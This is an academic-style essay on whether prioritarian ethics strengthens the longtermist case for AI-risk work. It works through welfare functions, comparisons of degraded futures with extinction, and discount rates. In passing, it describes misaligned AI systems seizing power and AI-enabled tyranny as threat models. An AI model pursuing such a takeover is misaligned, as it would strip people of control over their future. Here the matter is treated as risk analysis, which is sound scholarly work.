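# Badly Off Survivors of AI Catastrophes and Priority to the Worse Off

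## The objection from a richer future and the reply from bad survival

Prioritarianism holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarianism, its main rival, counts the benefit the same whoever gets it. Prioritarians mostly argue about how to share things among people alive now, but the view also applies across generations. It seems to count against spending on the distant future, including on work to reduce the risks from advanced AI, because future people will probably be richer than we are. One reply is that an AI catastrophe might leave some people alive in worse conditions than ours, and a prioritarian should care most about them.

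### The priority view

The view became prominent through a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The disabled child could get special treatment in the city, while the healthy child would flourish in the suburb. Parfit roughly puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 and the disabled child's at 10 if the family moves to the city, and at 25 and 9 if it moves to the suburb. A utilitarian picks the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 for the city. A prioritarian may pick the city, because one unit of well-being for the worse-off child may matter more than five for the other.

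The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formulas. Let w₁ to w_N stand for the lifetime well-being of each of N people. Then

utilitarian value = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

prioritarian value = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N)

The priority function f is increasing, so more well-being is always better, and strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before.

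How much less a benefit counts when it goes to someone better off depends on the function f. If f is the square root, the city scores 7.63 and the suburb 8.00, so this prioritarian prefers the suburb, as the utilitarian does. A steeper function such as −1/w (which works only for positive levels) gives −0.150 for the city and −0.151 for the suburb, which ranks the city slightly higher. Prioritarianism is a family of rankings, and Parfit leaves the strength of the priority to judgment. Claims about what "a prioritarian" would choose are usually about one with a steep enough function.

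On this view only a person's absolute level matters. Parfit compares it to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. A badly off person's claim therefore does not depend on whether they live in the same community as better-off people, or even know that those people exist. This reasoning is not limited to people who are alive at the same time.

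Parfit's units are units of well-being, not money. An extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, as utilitarians also accept. Prioritarians then give each unit of well-being less weight the better off its recipient is. If our descendants are rich, a dollar spent on them buys less well-being, and prioritarians give that well-being less weight.

### Why longtermists care about AI

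*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) describes longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) sets out the usual case in three premises: far-future people matter morally, there may be a great many of them, and we can predictably affect how the far future goes. The strong version of longtermism holds that the long-term future is the key priority rather than one of several.

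The claim that we can predictably affect the far future is the hardest to defend, since the effects of most actions seem to fade or become impossible to trace. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) respond by looking for conditions that would last a very long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the obvious example. Rule by an AI system far more capable than humans might be another, because such a system would not age, could copy itself, and could monitor all of society. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. The system might take power to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian government might get it first, end all opposition with AI police and an AI army, and eventually hand control to an AI successor with the ruler's goals built in.

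They also compared AI work with bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI they assumed, in 2021, at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. On their most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives. They acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. The comparison is also utilitarian. It gives a unit of well-being the same weight in a rich future as in a poor village today, and a prioritarian will object to that equal weighting.

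### The objection

The objection is older than the debate about AI. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, describes its role in climate economics, where critics of deep emissions cuts asked why the present should pay for descendants who might be 2 to 15 times richer even after severe climate damage. The cuts could also fall heavily on today's poor. Carried over to AI, the argument runs like this:

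1. A benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is.
2. Future people will be richer than we are, and much better off than the poorest people alive today.
3. Work on AI risk mainly benefits future people, while work on global poverty benefits the poorest people alive today.
4. So a unit of well-being gained through AI work counts for less than a unit gained through poverty work.
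5. So, for a prioritarian, AI work loses ground to poverty work and may rank below it.

Giving less weight to benefits for the rich weakens the case for AI work but does not necessarily defeat it. On the cautious estimate above, AI work beats bed nets by 4,000 to 1. To reverse that, a benefit to a rich future person would have to count for less than one four-thousandth of an equal benefit to a poor person today. Some priority functions are that steep, but mild ones are not. Rendall makes the same point about climate policy, arguing that even with extra weight on the badly off, the luxuries of enough rich people can outweigh the needs of the poor. The objection therefore succeeds only if the priority function is steep or the longtermist's numbers are in doubt. Many people do doubt those numbers, and for them the discount could easily tip the comparison toward bed nets.

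The premise that future people will be richer is also doubtful because it assumes things go well. Rendall grants that growth will probably continue but points out that this isn't certain, and that a climate disaster could impoverish people for decades, for centuries or for good. The point applies even more strongly to AI, because the work in question aims to stop things from going badly, and it makes little sense to assume they will go well when working out who would benefit from that work.

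### The reply

1. Some failed AI transitions would leave people alive.
2. In some of these, the survivors would be worse off than we are.
3. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whenever that person lives.
4. So the survivors would have the strongest claims to our help.
5. We can do something now to make such outcomes less likely.
6. So preventing those outcomes deserves priority.

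The reply changes the level from which we measure the benefit. In the objection, the people AI work helps are already rich, and the work makes a good life slightly better or more secure. In the reply, they would be destitute or oppressed if the work failed, so its success lifts them from a very low level, where the priority function is steepest. Different people might exist in the two futures, which complicates the comparison, but the survivors would be badly off either way. Extinction involves no such low level, because it leaves nobody to be badly off.

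The argument has a gap. The survivors in premise 2 are worse off than *we* are, and "we" includes many comfortable people, but the alternative use of the money is to help the poorest people alive. To have the strongest claims, the survivors would have to be worse off than today's poorest, and a fall from the living standard of a rich country to that of a middling one would not make them so. If they are not, the argument has to depend on how many survivors there would be, and then it looks more like the ordinary longtermist argument with a moderate extra weight attached.

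Rendall's version for climate change avoids part of this problem by having policymakers minimize expected deprivation. This is the probability that people fall below a decent life, multiplied by the share of all present and future people at risk and by the severity of the shortfall. Rendall argues that, because so many people may live in the future, any significant chance of permanent impoverishment outweighs even a high chance that poverty continues in parts of the world for a few more generations. Rendall gives absolute priority to bringing people up to a sufficient life and uses prioritarian weights for the more severe deprivation below it, so the view is not purely prioritarian.

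The argument also does not automatically apply to AI. Runaway warming would very plausibly leave people alive and poor. An AI catastrophe might do the same, but it might instead kill everyone or leave people comfortable but powerless. Neither of those outcomes would produce the destitute survivors the reply depends on.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Longtermists usually discuss such outcomes under the heading of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why the term should not simply mean extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. Even premature extinction need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings took our place and lived well. A definition that accounted for both points would still omit cases that worry researchers about as much. Greaves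 lists a war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence and never rebuild an advanced civilization, a permanent totalitarian world government, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people.

What these cases have in common is a huge loss, and the wider definitions differ over what is lost. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who wrote two of the standard accounts, speak of humanity's potential. Greaves asks what that means. Suppose it means the best future that is still possible. Then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would have destroyed hardly any potential, which seems wrong. Greaves concludes that potential, sensibly understood, amounts to expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An existential catastrophe is then an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's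 expected value. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is its expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α is deliberately vague, and Greaves would accept 90% or 50%. The event must also cause the loss and not merely reveal it. If a dictatorship secretly made its rule permanent and the public found out decades later, the takeover would be the catastrophe and the discovery only evidence of it.

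An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future, in Greaves's sense of "potential". A prioritarian needs a slightly different category, because this definition concerns the size of the total loss. That loss could come from fewer lives or from worse ones, and only worse lives give anyone a claim to priority. The definition also requires permanence, so a breakdown that ended after two centuries might not qualify, even though several generations would have lived and died in misery.

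A better term here is "degraded future", meaning one in which people survive an AI catastrophe but live much worse lives than they would have without it. Three kinds come up most often. In a collapse, the industry, trade and government that large populations depend on break down, and the survivors have to live on what remains. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend, seize effectively all power, and any survivors live on whatever terms those systems allow. In an AI-backed tyranny, a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to hold power over everyone else.

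"Much worse than they would have had" is relative to a future that might have been very good. People in a degraded future could fall far short of that and still live better than a subsistence farmer does now.

### An argument without a standard text

The reply has no standard statement. It takes the extra weight for the worse off from Parfit and later work on distribution, the concern with impoverished descendants from climate ethics, and the non-extinction catastrophes from research on existential risk. Few writers have combined these ideas. Greaves and MacAskill suggest in one sentence that prioritarianism strengthens their case. An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* listed extra weight for the badly off among the objections, in a subsection of less than a page. Barrett and Schmidt discuss three kinds of egalitarianism in their section on equality, but not the priority view.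 Any version of the reply is therefore partly a reconstruction, and an objection that defeats one version may not work against others.

Every version of the reply depends on four mostly empirical questions. The first is how bad the survivors' lives would be compared with those of today's poorest people, rather than today's average. The second is how likely such futures are, as distinct from extinction or comfortable disempowerment (disempowerment is the loss of human control over the future, whatever people's standard of living). The third is how long they would last, since a degraded future that lasts a thousand years contains far more badly off people than one that ends within a lifetime. The fourth is how far anyone can prevent them at a given cost. Poverty work has an initial advantage on this last question, because charities can estimate the effect of a bed net, while nobody has a comparable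 estimate of how much a year of AI safety research lowers the chance of a tyranny or a collapse.

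## How the priority view values people who survive but live badly

A degraded future is worse than a prosperous one on any view that gives weight to well-being. Whether it is better or worse than extinction is harder to say, and the answer affects what to work on, since some projects would make extinction less likely while others would improve survivors' lives. Giving priority to the worse off changes this comparison, and when survivors' lives are poor but worth living, the change is in the opposite direction from the one required for the reply to work.

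### A worked comparison

Let zero represent a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Positive numbers represent lives worth living, and negative numbers represent lives in which the bad outweighs the good. In *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, Francis (2022) treats a life at 25 as equal in value to 25 years at some fixed good quality of life. On that scale, a life at 100 is long and very good. A life at 4 might last just as long but include hardship that cancels nearly everything good in it.

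Suppose that everyone lives at 100 if the AI transition goes well. Four degraded futures contain the same number of people, all living at +25, +4, −25 or −100. The prioritarian in this example uses the priority function

f(w) = 1 − exp(−w/50)

All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows what levels of well-being a real AI catastrophe would produce. The example also treats each future as certain, so it leaves open whether priority should apply to the well-being people actually get or to their expected well-being.

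People who never exist count as 0, and so does a neutral life, because f(0) = 0. A life at 100 has a value of 0.8647, so extinction loses that much for each person who would have lived. If those people live at +25 instead, each life has a value of 0.3935, and the loss is 0.4712 per person, or 54% of the loss from extinction. A utilitarian would put it at 75%.

| Future | Loss as a share of the loss from extinction: utilitarian | Prioritarian |
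|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +25 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Everyone at +4 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Extinction | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone at −25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Everyone at −100 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

Relative to extinction, the priority view makes poor lives that are worth living count as less bad, and lives below neutral count as much worse. Above zero, the first units of well-being add the most value, so a life at 25 has a quarter of the well-being of a life at 100 but 46% of its value. Below zero, the curve keeps getting steeper, so each further unit of misery lowers the value by more than the one before.

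Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that under any strictly concave function that passes through zero, not just the one used here, a life at −w subtracts more value than a life at +w adds. In the example, it takes 1.6 lives at +25 to balance one at −25, and more than seven at +100 to balance one at −100.

The prioritarian loss also depends on how welfare is distributed among survivors. Suppose half the survivors live at +75 and half at −25, as they might under a regime that treats its supporters well and torments everyone else. The average is +25, so a utilitarian puts the loss at 0.75, the same as if everyone lived at +25, but the prioritarian loss rises from 0.54 to 0.93. The number of survivors matters too. If only a tenth as many people survive at +25, the prioritarian loss is 0.95, because most of the people who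 would have lived don't exist. If a tenth as many survive at −25, the loss is 1.08, which is less bad than the full population living at that level.

### Why a stronger claim can go with a smaller loss

The priority view treats a future full of badly off people as less of a disaster than utilitarianism does, which may seem odd for a view built on concern for them. In *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, Lumer (2005) distinguishes the height of the curve from its slope. The height at w is the moral value of a whole life at that level of well-being, and the slope is the moral weight of a small gain in well-being for someone already at that level.

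The curve is steeper the worse off someone is, both above and below zero. A small benefit counts 4.5 times as much for someone at +25 as for someone at +100, 6.8 times as much at +4, 12 times at −25 and 55 times at −100. So a survivor at +4 has a far stronger claim to help than a prosperous person does. But the comparison with extinction is between the survivor's whole life and no life at all, and the first four units of that life already fall on a steep part of the curve.

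The difference shows up when we compare projects, measuring each gain as a share of the loss from extinction:

- Turning extinction into survival at +4 is worth 4% to a utilitarian and 9% to a prioritarian.
- Lifting survivors from +4 to +25 is worth 21% and 37%.
- Lifting survivors from −25 to +4 is worth 29% and 84%.
- Turning survival at +4 into full prosperity is worth 96% and 91%.

Prioritarians give relatively more weight than utilitarians to making a bad future survivable or less bad, and slightly less to replacing a poor future with a rich one. The reply is mostly about the last kind of project, since it concludes that we should prevent the catastrophe. Priority weights substantially strengthen it only if the survivors' wellbeing would be below zero, or if the alternative is something other than preventing extinction, such as helping today's poor.

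### The deaths of people now alive

The discussion so far covers only the future people who would never exist because of extinction. Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, which is a separate loss.

If a life at 100 is spread evenly over 80 years, at 1.25 units a year, a child who dies at ten has had 12.5 units instead of 100. This lowers the prioritarian sum by 0.64, about three-quarters of the loss when a person never exists. Many people would say that the child's death is much worse than a stranger never being conceived, and a sum over whole lives can't reflect that.

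If future people count fully, the deaths are still a small part of what is bad about extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the people now alive make up less than one in ten thousand. But for someone who thinks it is no loss when a happy person never exists, the deaths are most of what is bad about extinction, and a degraded future in which people live at +4 is clearly preferable to it.

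A degraded future would also involve deaths. A collapse could kill much of the population before it impoverished the rest, so a comparison with extinction has to count deaths on both sides.

### Neutral lives and critical levels

The priority view's valuation of badly off survivors depends heavily on whether their lives would fall below zero, which Lumer sets at a life equivalent to not having lived. Lumer suggests that lives below zero will hardly ever occur, because people approaching that level would kill themselves or die of grief. This conjecture looks weak for prisoners whom someone else is determined to keep alive, but Lumer's argument does not rely on it.

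Surveys offer a little evidence about how people fare under ordinary hardship. Mogensen cites one in which about 84% of respondents worldwide called themselves very happy or quite happy. In Uzbekistan, a country with modest incomes and an authoritarian government, 64% said they were very happy. Mogensen notes that people may overstate their happiness. Citizens of an authoritarian state may have extra reason to do so. Still, it would be rash to assume that poverty or lack of political freedom is enough to make a life not worth living.

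On some theories, adding a person to the world makes an outcome better only if that person's well-being is above a critical level that is higher than neutral. One reason to set the level there is to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Another reason, which Mogensen describes, is to value one long life above several short ones with the same total well-being.

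In the prioritarian version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a person at level w contributes f(w) − f(c), where c is the critical level. Suppose c = 10 and the survivors are again at +4. A utilitarian then values each prosperous life at 90 and each survivor's life at −6, so replacing a prosperous life with a survivor's loses 96, which is 1.07 times the 90 lost through extinction. The prioritarian values are 0.683 and −0.104, which give a ratio of 1.15. With this critical level, the survivors' future is worse than extinction on both views, and priority makes it look worse instead of better.

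This would suit the reply, but it has an unattractive consequence. On the prioritarian version, a world of ten people at +4 scores −1.04, while a world with a single person at −25 scores −0.83. The view therefore prefers one person whose life is not worth living to ten people whose lives are. Francis finds it utterly compelling that a population of good lives is better than a population of bad ones, and a critical level violates that principle. There is also the possibility, which Mogensen mentions, that many people alive today have lives only barely worth living. If so, a critical level of 10 implies that their births made the world worse, an awkward result for a view meant to express concern for the badly off. (Helping them once they exist matters as much as before, because f(c) cancels out when the population is fixed.)

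Without a critical level, prioritarians have the opposite problem. Twelve people at +4 together score 0.92, more than one person at 100, although they have only 48 units of well-being in total. Francis argues that prioritarians can't avoid sometimes preferring less well-being spread among more people. If there is one person at 100, adding a second whose life is barely worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. Any prioritarian should then call it an improvement to redistribute so that both have slightly under 50, even though a little well-being is lost. So two people at just under 50 are not worse than one at 100. A critical level blocks the first step for very poor lives, but Francis shows that the problem comes back at higher levels. With c = 10, two people at 45 still rank above one at 100.

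Holtug raises a related worry in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, which is that prioritarianism seems to favor creating a person at a low positive level over giving the same amount of well-being to someone who already has a positive level. In the example without a critical level, creating someone at +4 adds 0.077, while raising an existing person from 25 to 29 adds 0.047.

Parfit responded by limiting prioritarian principles to cases in which the same people exist in every outcome. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, also holds that the simplest form of the view is untenable once populations vary, but proposes revised forms. Using priority weights to compare survival with extinction therefore requires an additional assumption, which may be reasonable but which Parfit, the view's best-known defender, declined to make.

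### Functions that work below zero

Some priority functions can't make the comparison at all. The square root of a negative number is not a real number, and the logarithm has no value at zero or below. Both belong to the Atkinson family, which the legal scholar Matthew Adler favors. Its members have the form

f(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ sets the strength of the priority, and the logarithm fills the gap at γ = 1. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that these functions need a ratio scale for well-being, meaning one with a real zero point, as length has and the Celsius scale does not. In return, switching to larger or smaller units never changes their rankings.

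Nebel (2021) argues in *Utils and Shmutils* that prioritarians should reject the whole family of functions. Some of the functions are undefined for negative well-being, so a single life below zero leaves the sum undefined and the view can't rank the options. Others are defined there but give the wrong results. With γ = 3, the score rises as a miserable person gets more miserable. With γ = 2/3, the function favors taking well-being from the most miserable people and giving it to the slightly less miserable.

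One fix is to move the zero point down until nobody is below it, but it is hard to say where to put it. Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life to put it at, since any life could apparently contain more suffering. We could instead use the lowest level that anyone reaches in the options under consideration, but then adding an option that nobody would choose can change how the others rank. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. With zero at their current level, helping both comes out better under the square root. Now add an option that makes each of them 100 units worse off. Zero moves down to that level, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping Bob alone comes out better. Similarly, considering a new and more horrible AI catastrophe could change how we ranked the old ones.

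The exponential function in the example avoids these problems because it has a value at every level of well-being and always rises, but at a decreasing rate. Lumer also concludes that exponential functions best fit prioritarian intuitions, though using them involves further commitments.

Under this function, the priority given to one person over another depends only on how many units of well-being separate them. A small benefit to someone at 0 counts 2.7 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 50, and the ratio is the same between −100 and −50. The function's constant, here 50, has to be an amount of well-being rather than a bare number, because measuring in half-units would turn 50 into 100. Nebel's broader proposal, that these functions should apply to quantities of well-being with units attached, would allow such a constant.

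The formula also limits how high a life can score, but not how low. No life can score more than 1, which is 16% more than a life at 100, while one person at about −691 would cancel out a million of the best possible lives. Prioritarians who find that excessive can choose a larger constant, but the results below zero are very sensitive to it. With a constant of 100, survivors at −100 are 3.7 times as bad as extinction, and with 25 they are 56 times as bad. For survivors at +4, the same change only lowers the multiple from 0.94 to 0.85. So the claim that priority softens the judgment on poor but decent lives is fairly robust, but any precise multiple for terrible ones mostly reflects the choice of constant.

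### Absolute priority and sufficiency

Some philosophers want stronger protection for the badly off than any set of weights provides. One such view, leximin, ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by the second worst off, and so on. It was designed for fixed populations, so to compare survival with extinction we need to decide how it treats people who never exist. If we assign them the neutral level, leximin ranks extinction above any future in which even one person is slightly below that level.

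That goes much further than the reply. Among 10¹⁴ people, some will have lives not worth living however well AI turns out. Leximin, extended in this way, would therefore rank extinction above the prosperous future as well as the degraded ones, and give us no reason to prevent the catastrophe that kills everyone. A narrower view gives absolute priority only to people below neutral. Francis objects that, on this view, we should spare one person a pinprick that pushes them just below zero and let trillions suffer much greater harms that leave them just above it.

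Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* defends a related view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering. It argues that this view need not favor extinction all things considered, because one can combine it with other principles about what is valuable. This is a fair defense of holding the principle, but if the other principles can override it, misery no longer has absolute priority in the overall ranking and must be weighed against other values.

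Sufficiency views give absolute priority to people below some threshold of a decent life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that counts each person's well-being only up to the threshold, applies the priority function, and uses well-being above the threshold only to break ties. With the threshold at 30, each prosperous person scores 0.451 and each survivor at +25 scores 0.393, so the degraded future is only 13% as bad as extinction.

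The result is very different if we instead count shortfalls below the threshold, as Rendall's expected deprivation does. Extinction leaves nobody to fall short, so any future with people at +25 counts as worse than extinction. Both calculations use the same threshold and differ only in how they score people who never exist. Rendall uses deprivation to compare the claims of present and future poor people, where that difference matters less, but it is a poor guide to whether survival is better than extinction.

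### Whole lives and single moments

"Worse off" can mean having a worse life as a whole or being in a worse condition now. PhilPapers' *Priority and Prioritarianism* describes the whole-life reading as standard but notes that some versions of the priority view depart from it. When a catastrophe interrupts people's lives, the two readings can give different answers about who is worse off.

Suppose a 60-year-old lives through a collapse and a child is born just afterwards. Both now live in the conditions of a life at +4, which gives 0.05 units a year. The older person has already had 75 units and gets one more over the next 20 years, for a lifetime total of 76. The child gets 4 over 80 years. Under whole-life priority, a small benefit to the child counts 4.2 times as much as the same benefit to the 60-year-old, even if they share a house and eat the same food. Under priority by moment, the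 two benefits count equally.

Whole-life priority and priority by moment both have uncomfortable implications. If conditions fall to those of a life at −25, the 60-year-old still ends up with a lifetime total of about 69, so whole-life priority counts them as well off even though they are in constant misery. Priority by moment implies helping a rich person who is having a terrible afternoon before a poor person who is having a pleasant one.

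Whether we apply the priority function to whole lives or to each year separately makes a large difference for short catastrophes. Suppose a person has five years at the −25 rate in an otherwise prosperous life of 80 years. For a utilitarian, those five years reduce the value of the life by 7.8%. With whole-life priority the reduction is 2.6%, because the person still has a very good life overall. If we apply the function to each year, with the constant scaled down to match, it is 11%. So on the standard whole-life reading, a brief breakdown matters less than it does to a utilitarian, and the worst off are mostly people who spend their whole lives in the degraded future.

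### People who would not otherwise have existed

People born generations after a catastrophe raise what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Which particular child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and a catastrophe would change when, and with whom, almost everyone had children. After a few generations, the degraded future and the prosperous one would probably have nobody in common. Someone born in the degraded future with a welfare level of +4 has a life worth living and would never have existed if we had prevented the catastrophe, so we can't say that preventing it would have benefited that person. This is awkward for the priority view, which gives extra weight to benefits to the worse off.

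Prioritarians can answer that their view ranks outcomes by the pattern of well-being, regardless of who has which level. A billion people at 100 is then a better outcome than a billion other people at 4. The worked comparison relies on this answer, which seems right as a judgment about outcomes. But it means giving up the reply's assertion that the survivors have the strongest *claims* to prevention, since prevention would do nothing for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another answer, which assumes that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Many philosophers reject that assumption, but if it holds, being born into prosperity counts as a large benefit and being born at +4 as a small one.

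The problem is less severe for lives below zero. Most people think it is bad to create someone whose life is not worth living, whatever they think about failing to create happy people. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding miserable lives makes the world worse, but adding good ones makes it neither better nor worse. A future in which people live at −25 would then be a grave concern, while one in which they live at +4 would hardly be a concern at all.

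Populations with lives both above and below zero are more complicated. Mogensen starts with one person at 5 and adds two people at 1, which on this view doesn't make things worse. Changing the two newcomers' levels to −1 and 5 then looks like an improvement, since one gains 4 and the other loses 2. So the original one-person world can't be better than the final one, even though the final one includes a miserable life. A defender of the asymmetry therefore can't condemn a degraded future just because some people in it are below zero.

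None of this matters for survivors who are already alive when the catastrophe happens. Take a ten-year-old who has had ten good years and then lives another 70 in conditions that would give a whole life a value of +4. This child ends up with 16 units instead of 100. The same child exists in both futures and is much worse off in one of them, so even Parfit's restricted version of the view applies. If the conditions would give a whole life a value of −25, the child's lifetime total is about −9, lower than the 12.5 of a ten-year-old who dies on the first day of the catastrophe.

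If an AI catastrophe happened in the next few decades, billions of people alive today could be in that child's position, or an older person's version of it. This gives a prioritarian a reason to care about degraded futures without settling the disputes about people who might never exist. But the reason is weaker than the one longtermists usually have in mind, because it covers billions of people instead of 10¹⁴, and whole-life priority gives less weight to many of them because they have already lived well.

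## How a small chance of an impoverished future changes the case

Economists worked out most of this argument for climate change before anyone applied it to AI. They asked how much we should pay to protect people who will probably be richer than us, and how the answer changes if those people might be poorer. Even a small chance of impoverishment can change the answer a lot, although the effect depends on how prioritarians handle risk.

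### Climate policy when growth is assumed

The social cost of carbon is the loss of consumption today that would be as bad as the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Adler and Treich show that priority to the worse off lowers this figure whenever future generations are better off than we are, because the damage then falls on people whose well-being gets less weight than that of the people who pay to prevent it. In a simple two-period model, they find that a prioritarian leaves less to a richer second generation than a utilitarian would.

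In a later chapter also called *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Ferranna and Fleurbaey (2022) conclude that prioritarians tend to favor more lenient climate policies than utilitarians who don't discount future well-being. They attribute this to the assumption of economic and social progress, and add that the result weakens if a catastrophe could threaten the living conditions of future people, or of the poorest among them.

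Their comparison is with utilitarians who don't discount, but many economists give well-being less weight simply because it comes later. Zuber and Fleurbaey, in *Discounting and Intergenerational Ethics*, treat that as a question about impartiality between generations, separate from priority to the worse off. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They used RICE, a model of the climate and the economy that divides the world into regions, to compare a utilitarian who discounts well-being by 1% a year with a prioritarian who doesn't discount it. On their central assumptions, the prioritarian's social cost of carbon was higher.

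When Americans paid to cut emissions, the prioritarian figure was between $2,000 and $5,100 a ton, depending on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It was much lower when Africans paid, or when every region paid in proportion to its consumption, because a dollar matters more to a poor person. These figures don't show that priority favors strict climate policy. Dropping the 1% discount raised the figure by more than priority lowered it, and stronger priority always lowers it if the people paying are poorer than everyone who will live later. RICE also leaves out risk and assumes that every region keeps growing, so these figures can't reflect a future in which people become poor.

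### Growth as a gamble

Rendall accepts that it would be wrong to make today's poor pay for tomorrow's rich. But discounting future benefits on the assumption that people will be richer is a gamble, even if the odds are good. Rendall cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who in 2009 put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at roughly 5%. Weitzman called such estimates crude and argued that this was a reason for more caution.

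The usual grounds for discounting apply only to gains for people who will be better off than we are, so they give us no reason to discount a loss that would leave people worse off than us. Such a loss could be permanent, whereas today's poverty should eventually end if growth continues. If growth stops, the likely cause is runaway warming or some other catastrophe. A chance of permanent impoverishment therefore weighs heavily when Rendall minimizes expected deprivation.

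To see how much depends on permanence, suppose that 3 billion people will live deprived lives over the next few generations if we do nothing about poverty, and that a catastrophe would leave its victims equally deprived. If it impoverished all of the 10¹⁴ people in the cautious estimate of the future population, a chance of 1 in 33,000 would produce as much expected deprivation as today's poverty. If it lasted two centuries, with 10 billion lives in each, the chance would have to be 15%. (A donor should compare how much each project reduces these totals, but the totals show how much is at stake.)

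Rendall compares prevention to life insurance. A worker who expects to leave a large inheritance should still insure against the chance of dying when the market has crashed and leaving the family penniless. The heirs can also help pay the premium. If governments paid for prevention by borrowing, or by investing less in other things, part of the cost would fall on descendants who will be rich if things go well. The money needn't come out of aid budgets, so the conflict with helping today's poor is less severe than the objection suggests. But a donor with a fixed sum to give still has to choose between prevention and helping today's poor.

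In a footnote, Rendall concedes a problem raised by the legal scholar Richard Posner. With enough future people, even a tiny chance of permanent poverty might require us to spend everything above subsistence on preventing it. This problem may seem remote when the chance of catastrophe is 5%. But for AI, the relevant probability is that a catastrophe happens, people survive it, they live badly, and they never recover, which could be small even if each step is fairly likely given the ones before.

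### A negative discount rate

A discount rate is the yearly return a project needs to justify spending money on it today. At the 1.4% a year that the British government's Stern Review used for climate policy, $1 spent today has to return about $4 after a century. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, argue that the right rate for climate policy may be below zero, because future growth is uncertain and climate policies bring the most benefit when things go badly. At a negative rate, a project can be worth spending a dollar on today even if we expect it to return less than a dollar.

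A two-state example shows how this works. In *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (2013), Fleurbaey and Zuber give a general formula for any number of people and possible outcomes. If everyone within a generation is equally well off, and the future is either good or bad, it reduces to

δ = (1/t) × ln( v₀ / [(1 − q) × v_G + q × v_B] )

Here δ is the discount rate and t is the number of years. The value of an extra dollar is v₀ to someone today, v_G to someone in the good future and v_B to someone in the bad one. The share of the project's expected payoff that arrives in the bad future is q. For a project that pays the same amount in both futures, q is the probability of the bad one.

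Suppose there is a 95% chance that people a century from now will be four times as rich as we are, and a 5% chance that they will have a quarter of what we have. Suppose also that, for a utilitarian, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, so it is v₀ = 1 today, v_G = 0.25 in the good future and v_B = 4 in the bad one. If a project pays the same in both futures, the term in square brackets is 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.44, and the annual discount rate is 0.83%. If 80% of the expected payoff arrives in the bad future, the term is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.25, and the rate is −1.18%. The rate is negative whenever more than a fifth of the expected payoff arrives in the bad future.

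Giving priority to the worse off makes the value of a dollar fall faster as people get richer. If well-being is the logarithm of consumption, a suitable exponential priority function makes the value of a dollar inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so v_G is 0.0625 and v_B is 16. But prioritarians disagree about how to apply the priority function when outcomes are uncertain. Ex post prioritarianism applies it to the well-being people would have in each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes. Ex ante prioritarianism first calculates each person's expected well-being, then applies the function to that.

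| What $1 spent today must return, on average, after a century | Utilitarian | Ex post prioritarian | Ex ante prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is certain | $4.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 5% chance of the bad future, same payoff in both | $2.29 | $1.16 | $7.96 |
| 5% chance of the bad future, 80% of the expected payoff in it | $0.31 | $0.08 | $1.07 |

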